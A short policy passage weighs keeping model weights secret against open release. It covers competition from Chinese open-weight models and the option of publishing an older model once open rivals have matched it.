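A company that commits to keeping a model's weights secret can't release that model openly. Open models let independent researchers study and modify a system without asking its developer, and they also attract users. 80,000 Hours credits free downloads with making Chinese models popular around the world, including in the United States. If American companies kept all their weights secret, Chinese developers would face less competition for these users.

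The conflict is sharpest for the newest models. A company could protect its best model and publish an older one once a Chinese open-weight model had matched the older one's performance. At the measured lag, that would happen about four to nine months after the older model's release. Publishing it would then give Chinese developers little they didn't already have. The company would still need to check that the older model was safe to publish, because it could not withdraw the weights after people had downloaded them.
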